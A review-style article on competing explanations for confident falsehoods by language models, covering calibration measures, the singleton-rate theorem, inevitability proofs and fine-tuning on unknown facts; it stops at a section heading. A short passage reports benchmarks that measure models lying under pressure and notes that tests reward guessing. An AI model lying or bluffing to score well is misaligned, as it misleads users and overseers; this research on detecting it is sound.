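# Competing explanations for why language models state falsehoods confidently

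## What a confident falsehood is and how it is measured

A confident falsehood is a specific, plausible and false statement that a language model makes without any sign of doubt. Most papers call it a hallucination. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked these three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT replied that the letters can stand for different things, but that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers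 are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the initials. None of the chatbots answered "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know", which both appear in a diagram in the same paper.

An explanation of these answers may account for the false content, such as why DeepSeek produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy" instead of the right words. It may account for why the model answered at all, when it could have abstained (declined to answer) or asked where the user had seen the letters. Or it may account for the tone, since a model can offer a guess and label it as one. An explanation of one of these can fail to explain the others. If the training text never spelled out PGGB, that would explain why a model cannot give the right expansion, but not why it gives a wrong one, let alone why it begins with "Of course!". ChatGPT's reply did mention that the letters were ambiguous, but it didn't suggest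 that its expansion might be wrong.

Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible response that contains a falsehood as an error, whatever its tone. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the word only for errors stated without appropriate qualification. They treat a wrong answer with an honest hedge as a hypothesis for the user to check. Many published "hallucination rates" are based on the broader definition, so they include hedged mistakes.

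### From next-token prediction to chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens already written. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36.

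Pretraining, the first training stage, adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents. After the PGGB question, it might write an answer or another quiz question, because either could follow in a real document. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training data at this stage contains only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

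Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If the judges like a confident tone, RLHF will reward it. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness, mostly for mathematics and code.

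### Confidence as probability, as a percentage and as tone

"The model was confident" can mean several things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states when prompted ("I am 80% sure"), and signals in its behaviour, such as hedging or refusing. Chatbot users normally see only the text, so they judge the model's confidence from its tone.

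Token probabilities attach to wordings, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have different probabilities although they give the same answer. To measure confidence in an answer however it is worded, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to the same question, group those that agree in meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

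A model's tone can differ greatly from the probability it assigns to its answer. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The variation between attempts suggests that the model had low confidence in any single title, but its wording didn't show this.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably match its accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models ten-choice questions from the test MMLU-Pro, then asked each model for the probability that its answer was right. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above that accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probability that the same models assigned to their chosen answers. Stated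 confidence was still higher than both when the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. The test was too hard for these small models, so one would expect the worst results here.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked 30 open models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. Within a task, the correlation between the rating and the answer's probability averaged only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averages over whole tasks and prompts correlated much better, at 0.48, but they don't help much in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

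*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use hedging words in their own private but consistent way, with "perhaps" always marking, say, 70% confidence. The study covered 13 models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, it used repeated sampling to estimate the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained the phrase. The averages for different phrases were close together, and the average for a given phrase changed between tasks. Much of the apparent stability in the ranking of phrases came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For that model, the presence of a hedge was much more informative about confidence than the choice of hedge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression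 in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the wording of models that write out long reasoning before they answer also agrees only moderately with their estimated confidence, and is highly decisive on difficult tasks.

Earlier studies disagree about which signal better predicts correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the signals are compared, even when the answers stay the same. Token probability therefore can't be assumed to be the true confidence, with the other two signals as distortions of it.

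### Guesses, mistakes and lies

Here, a lie is a statement that the model internally represents as false, and a guess is one for which the model has no settled answer. The PGGB expansions look like guesses, but one reply from each chatbot is not enough to prove it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the distinction into a test. They put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral wording. If the three answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief, and a reply under pressure that contradicts it counts as a lie. If the answers disagree, they class the model as having "no belief" and record no lie. The dissertation titles would presumably be such a case. Their definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone accept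 the falsehood, which they build into the situations and do not measure. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise counts lies only on questions where the model knows the true answer.

A model can also be wrong without guessing or lying. If it gives the same false answer every time, with high probability and in a sure tone, then its wording matches its internal state. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. Better reporting of uncertainty would not help, because the model is not uncertain.

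*HACK* (2025) labels false answers dishonest when they contradict knowledge the model holds. Whether that label fits depends on what "holds" means, and evidence from a model's internal states is hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that these states mainly reflect the recall of associations. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, so a true and a false statement about him may both draw on that association. Methods that try to detect truth from the internal states of Llama models did poorly on false answers that draw on such associations, in some cases no better than chance. Showing that a model "knew" its answer was false therefore takes more than showing that it has stored a related fact.

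### Calibration and a worked example

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence, and the definition works for any of the numerical kinds of confidence above. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the size of the group:

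$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with confidence that falls into three groups.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

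The ECE is 0.12. The model is overconfident when it is most sure and slightly underconfident when it is least sure, and both errors add to the total because the formula ignores their direction.

An expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without knowing how confidence was measured. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found an ECE of 0.085 using token probabilities and 0.625 using the model's stated confidence. On easier tests, the two methods gave similar ECEs, or stated confidence gave the lower one. Changing how they converted token probabilities into a confidence score also changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, which is more than the 0.085 they found for Llama-3.2-3B.

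Low ECE also does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table got 61 of 100 questions right. If it had reported 0.61 confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to trust. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The model's AUROC is about 0.62 if ties count as half.

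Yona and colleagues illustrated the practical effect of this difference by simulating a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical for factual questions. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining on low-confidence answers, the model also had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

### Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate

Tests of short factual questions usually sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstained (declined to answer). Accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate are the shares of all questions in these three categories. A model with 40 correct answers, 30 errors and 30 abstentions on 100 questions has an accuracy of 40%, although it is right on 57% of the questions it attempts. Accuracy alone does not show how the remaining questions split between errors and abstentions, so two models with equal accuracy can differ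 widely in how often they answer wrongly.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, allows this three-way count. The count does not record how confidently an answer is stated, so "It was 1962" and "I would guess 1962, but I'm not sure" are the same error if the year was 1963. An error rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own three-way scheme is deliberately simple.

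### Five explanations and their predictions

One explanation attributes the false content to the pretraining objective. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model which learns to produce plausible text will produce plausible errors about facts that follow no pattern and rarely recur in the training data, such as the birthdays of obscure people. They argue that models keep answering instead of abstaining because later training and tests reward guessing. When a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a guess can only help.

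Another explanation is that training on human preferences makes models less calibrated, which is most relevant to probability and tone. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that base models will be calibrated, at least when they answer without lengthy reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay calibrated after post-training.

Other researchers focus on the knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer reliably from what it learned and those it cannot. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models lack a good enough internal signal of where that line is. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) investigates the possibility that the signal exists but fails to control the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suggest that post-training repurposes a signal the base model already has.

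Finally, exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human-written text and generating from the model's own earlier output. A model that has written one wrong word must continue from it, a situation that was rare in its training text.

| Explanation | Base models | Effect of post-training | Chance of training honesty in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | Calibrated, with errors concentrated on facts that the training text states only once | Reduces falsehoods if it teaches abstention, possibly at the price of calibration | Good for abstention, but the missing facts stay missing |
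| Training and tests that reward guessing | No specific prediction, because the rewards come later | Keeps the model answering even when it is probably wrong | Good, once scoring stops favouring guesses |
| Loss of calibration after preference training | Probabilities match accuracy | Raises confidence without an equal rise in accuracy | Good, if training can preserve or restore the base model's probabilities |
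| Failure to detect the knowledge boundary | The signal of not knowing is weak, or present without controlling the answer | Helps only as far as it ties answering to a reliable signal | Poor if the signal is missing, better if it merely goes unused |
| Exposure bias | Errors multiply as an answer grows longer | Practice on the model's own output weakens the effect | Good for long answers, with little gain on one-word answers |

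Several of these explanations could be true together. They conflict most clearly over what a loss of calibration would mean. If preference training causes confident falsehoods, the loss of calibration is the damage itself. Kalai and colleagues, however, expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated, because a model that abstains where its training text would have stated a date no longer matches that text. Their theorem measures calibration differently from ECE, by comparing the total probability that the model and the training distribution each assign to the responses the model rates as likely. A drop in calibration after post-training could therefore fit either explanation, and telling them apart requires checking whether errors fell and abstentions rose at the same time.

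## Birthdays and the pretraining objective

On 11 May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew the date. In three attempts it replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three are wrong.

The wrong dates need little explanation, since someone who picks dates at random will miss three times in a row more than 99% of the time. It is harder to explain why the model gave a date at all when the prompt allowed it not to answer. According to the pretraining explanation, a model trained to imitate text will make up birthdays even if that text contains no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know". This can only partly explain the behavior of DeepSeek-V3, which had also gone through post-training.

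Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). One of their examples is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna". But a model that writes whole sentences from such probabilities will mostly describe lunches that nobody ate, even if it predicts sentences about lunch very well.

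### From generating text to classifying it

The later version of the argument compares generating text with deciding whether a given text is valid or an error, a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Their theorem shows that a calibrated base model that does badly at this classification must also do badly at generating text.

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$, which by assumption never produces an error. The model's distribution is $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to the texts in $E$.

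The classification test is a half-and-half mix. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$. The model serves as a classifier by means of a threshold: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. The share of the mix that this classifier gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The theorem is

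$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The term $\delta$ compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to that set.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the mix, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate. When the classifier rejects valid texts, those texts have some total probability in the training text, and a model with small $\delta$ puts about the same total below the threshold. At most $|V|$ valid texts are below the threshold, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they can hold little of that total,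 at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest has to go to errors.

Suppose people who write about Kalai's birthday always give the right date, but none of their sentences were in the model's training data. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It therefore wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up half of the mix, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The table compares this model with two others.

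| Response to the unseen birthday | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 365 dates, with equal probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always "03-07" | 1 | None | 100% |

The model that abstains can avoid errors despite the bound because its $\delta$ is as large as possible, since it puts all its probability on a response that the training text never gives. The model that always answers "03-07" has the same $\delta$ but is always wrong. On facts like this one, a model has to depart from the training distribution to avoid errors, but not every departure avoids them.

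### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text. This loss is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. OpenAI links the loss to $\delta$ by considering a small adjustment to a trained model, which multiplies the probability of every text in $T$, the set above the threshold, by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$.

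If the model assigns 60% of its probability to texts above the threshold and only 50% of the training text falls there, the slope is 0.1, and lowering $s$ a little will reduce the loss. At a local minimum, no small change in $s$ reduces the loss, so $\delta$ is zero. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, even though it has learned nothing. $\delta$ also depends on a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all levels of confidence. OpenAI cites the good calibration of GPT-4's base model on multiple-choice questions as evidence that real base models have a small $\delta$, but the two properties are related, not identical.

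### Facts that appear only once

The size of $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and will rarely write the second, whereas birthdays have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary facts" by giving each question one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. In the training text, the response to each question is either that answer or an abstention.

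A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any base model trained on those examples satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

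The singleton rate comes from an estimate by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953, now known as the Good-Turing estimate. It gives the probability that the next observation will be something new. If one observation is removed from a sample, it is new relative to the rest only if it occurred once. The share of observations that occurred once is therefore a good estimate of the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet in the sample. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern birthdays mentioned only once, about a fifth of future birthday statements will concern birthdays that the corpus lacks.

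The theorem guarantees errors on birthdays that the training text never gave. The singletons, which are birthdays that appear only once, just indicate how many birthdays are missing. Models may well forget facts they have seen only once, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

Training cannot be influenced by answers that were not in the data, so Kalai and colleagues treat the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. Any classifier is then wrong about these dates half the time on average. The first theorem doubles this error rate, so the bound is the whole share of unseen birthdays, which is close to the singleton rate, sr. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model that comes close to the bound. It stores every birthday in its data, including the singletons. For the rest, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model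 is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is about sr.

The same construction explains why adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. Those words would reflect what the writer knew, which has nothing to do with what the model has seen. If 30% of the statements about each person's birthday say that the date is unknown, a calibrated model asked about unseen birthdays will say "I don't know" 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%.

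### The bound with a singleton rate of 20%

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives a lower minimum because of its correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and a $\delta$ of zero, the formula works out as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | Correction for 364 wrong dates | Correction for sampling | Lower bound on error rate |
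|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 242% | None |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | About 8% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | About 18% |

The sampling correction mostly allows for chance, including the chance that the singleton rate is a poor estimate of the unseen share. At 1,000 examples, the correction is much larger than the other terms. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't show that small corpora produce honest models. For the model that remembers every birthday it has seen, the corresponding upper limit on the error rate is about 21% at 1 million examples and 20% at 100 million.

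The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If a corpus has eight statements of Einstein's birthday and one each for two other people, the rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors than the theorem guarantees.

The 20% figure is only an illustration, as neither version of the paper measures the singleton rate of birthdays in a real training corpus. Collecting more text would not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, the share that appears only once stays constant as the collection grows. Country capitals appear over and over, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem does not imply that a model must get any of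 them wrong, and in practice models rarely do.

### Experiments with film facts and biographies

The main empirical test is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. They took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated some facts more than others to control how many would appear only once, drew 5,000 training examples, and had each model generate 5,000 new lists. They counted a generated list as a hallucination if it matched none of the 20,000 facts.

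As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, though with a perfectly calibrated model it would have been about twice as large. The smaller increase is still consistent with the theory, because its lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, and these models were more miscalibrated when singletons were common.

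Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples an extra time. Doing this to 312 of the 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, while the singleton rate stayed the same. This supports the less obvious half of the theory, that a model can make fewer errors if it is less calibrated.

They ran the same test on four small language models, fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic biographies with details such as birth date, hometown and employer. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. T5-small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when asked directly for a detail stayed about level, although it would have kept improving without the repeated examples.

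In the two GPT-2 models, however, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, and repetition early in training reduced them by 8 to 10%. Today's chatbots mostly share GPT-2's basic design, in which one network continues a text, while T5 uses one network to process its input and another to generate its output. The smaller GPT-2 effect is therefore probably more relevant to them.

A bigger problem with treating repetition as a route to honesty is that the hallucination rates come from free generation, where the model chooses whom to write about. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so it generates uncertain ones less often. When someone asks for Kalai's birthday, the model can't switch to someone whose birthday it has learned well, such as Einstein, and none of these models learned to say "I don't know".

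The test is also not fully independent of the theory. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

### Letter counting, invented references and false text

Besides missing facts, a model that is badly suited to the task can also cause a high $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. When OpenAI researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with answers as high as 7. The question includes the spelling, but these models receive the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

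The theory expresses this with a quantity called opt, the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach. If opt is high, every calibrated model of that type will make errors, however much text it trains on. For example, a trigram model, an older type, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it no longer has access to the "she" or "he" that began the sentence, so it cannot choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". On an equal mix of the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. When each question has exactly one valid answer and the model cannot abstain, as in this example, the bound holds without assuming calibration.

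Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, and the singleton rate for titles should be low. Yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representations could be the cause, and note that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. These explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the fact. Kalai and colleagues work out opt for trigram models but not for any modern model, so the theory does not predict how often a chatbot should invent a reference.

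The theorems assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, to show that errors would arise even then. Real corpora contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and base models reproduce some of them. Unlike with the birthdays, if thousands of pages repeat the same mistake, a model can give it a high probability and repeat it on every attempt.

### A sure tone from an unsure model

The model in the birthday theorem spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so it has little confidence in any one of them. But the software has to pick one, and the sentence around it follows the training text, where people who state a birthday seldom hedge. The reader sees a plain statement of one date without the 364 alternatives. OpenAI notes that a literal report of the probabilities would sound odd, since nobody says they are "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

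The pretraining argument therefore explains falsehoods that sound confident but to which the model assigns low probability. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates fit this description, although three samples are far too few to show an even spread. If it had given "03-07" a hundred times in a row, the theorem would have been a poor explanation, because a model that concentrates its probability on one wrong date is badly calibrated. The cause would have to be something else, such as a false statement in the training text or a change during post-training.

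This also limits what the theorem implies about chatbots. It applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only where $\delta$ is small. The reason to expect a small $\delta$ is the pretraining objective, and post-training optimises other things. Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' continued guessing to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is another simplification. Kalai and Vempala concede that real facts overlap and that some are partly systematic. For example, a model that has read about a person's birthday party in October has a better than 1 in 365 chance of guessing the exact date, even if no text gives it. Kalai and Vempala add that having several facts in one document could make errors rarer than their bound suggests.

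### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers go further and argue that no language model can avoid hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a proof by diagonalisation, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to input $i$ as something other than model $i$'s output. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input.

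They also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many inputs. The proof assigns input $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so as written it establishes only one failure per model. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would fix this. Another of their theorems uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so any model that attempts it will be wrong infinitely often.

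These proofs treat a model as a function that always returns an answer. In the halting theorem, the only permitted outputs are 0 and 1. In the diagonal argument, a model may output "I don't know", but this differs from the "true" answer, so it counts as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues prove that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods. A model could decline to answer, which they partly acknowledge when they write that refusing "reveals incompleteness".

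OpenAI gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala, despite their paper's title, had already written that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

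The counterexample shows that a model can avoid hallucination in principle, but such a system is much less useful than a chatbot. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give an idea of how much a model must give up. Within Kalai and Vempala's original framework, they found that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. The model must never "innovate", meaning that it must give no probability to statements absent from its training data. True statements are rare in this framework, and the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, so nearly all of its innovation is false. If there are at least 364 unseen statements for every true one, there is at least a 90% chance that 97% or more of the innovation is false.

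An abstaining model can meet this condition, because training text contains the sentence "I don't know". The framework leaves out everything a model can work out by rule, such as a sum that no one has written down before. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, in which the rate of innovation closely tracked the rate of hallucination. However, their judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which tests its plausibility rather than its truth. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even while innovation continues.

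### What this implies for training honesty

If the pretraining account is right, an honest model has to give the birthdays it has learned and decline to give the rest. No fixed collection of human writing can teach this directly, because the right response depends on what a particular model has learned. Post-training can teach it if developers first test what the model has learned.

Suppose a calibrated model in the idealised birthday world has memorised the answers to 80% of questions and guesses on the other 20%. Its guesses are right once in 365 times, so abstaining on all of them would remove every error and lower accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. The model could easily identify its guesses, because it gives a memorised date nearly all of the probability and a guessed date almost none. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, abstaining enough to remove most of the errors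 also removed about half of the correct answers, because the model's confidence overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers. That overlap, which the singleton theorem leaves out, accounts for most of the difficulty of training models to be honest.

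## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers. The people who write these answers can't tell which facts a model learned in pretraining, so some of their answers contain facts the model lacks. In a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT", OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. According to the news site The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to turn that graph into answers.

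Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already knows this, it only learns to output what it knows. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never seen the answer, "Solo". The answer is correct, but the model can't get it from its own knowledge, so it learns to answer even when it doesn't know.

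*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already described a more general version of the problem. A model that imitates someone better informed has to guess the information it lacks, and then act as confidently as a person who had it. This would explain the confident tone as well as the false content, because whoever wrote "Solo" had no reason to hedge.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that training a model on an answer it does not know teaches it to invent answers only if it generalises from the example. Goldberg considered simply memorising the answer about Han Solo harmless but not very useful. Schulman and Goldberg both expected the problem to affect small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, since ChatGPT knows different facts. They saw reinforcement learning as the remedy because it scores the model's own answers.

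Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so it might teach the model the missing fact, as pretraining does. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models. However, that comparison used tasks such as summarising a given text, where the model doesn't need to recall the facts. Neither side had an experiment that varied how many unknown facts a model was learning.

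### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran that experiment on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most probable token and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

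| Category | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most-probable-token answer is right with all ten sets | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | It is right with some sets | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | It is never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tested the resulting models on separate questions. The training data did not contain the test answers, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining.

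The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy was usually highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. When half the training examples were Unknown, accuracy then fell from 43.0% to 38.8% by the fiftieth pass, when the model could reproduce every training answer. When all of them were Unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered reliably, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

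A simple linear formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. When half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points, close to the drop above. Goldberg had thought memorising an unknown answer was harmless, but here the damage grew as the model memorised.

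The effect also spread to kinds of question absent from the training data, though the coefficient on $U$ shrank to −3.0. For example, training on unknown answers about where places are could make a model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a habit of answering without supporting knowledge, as Schulman had suggested.

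Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples, the most familiar facts (40.5%), mainly because the model got better at answering other MaybeKnown questions. This result complicates a finding by Ghosal and colleagues, which *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises, that fine-tuning on widely known facts gives higher factual accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

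### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

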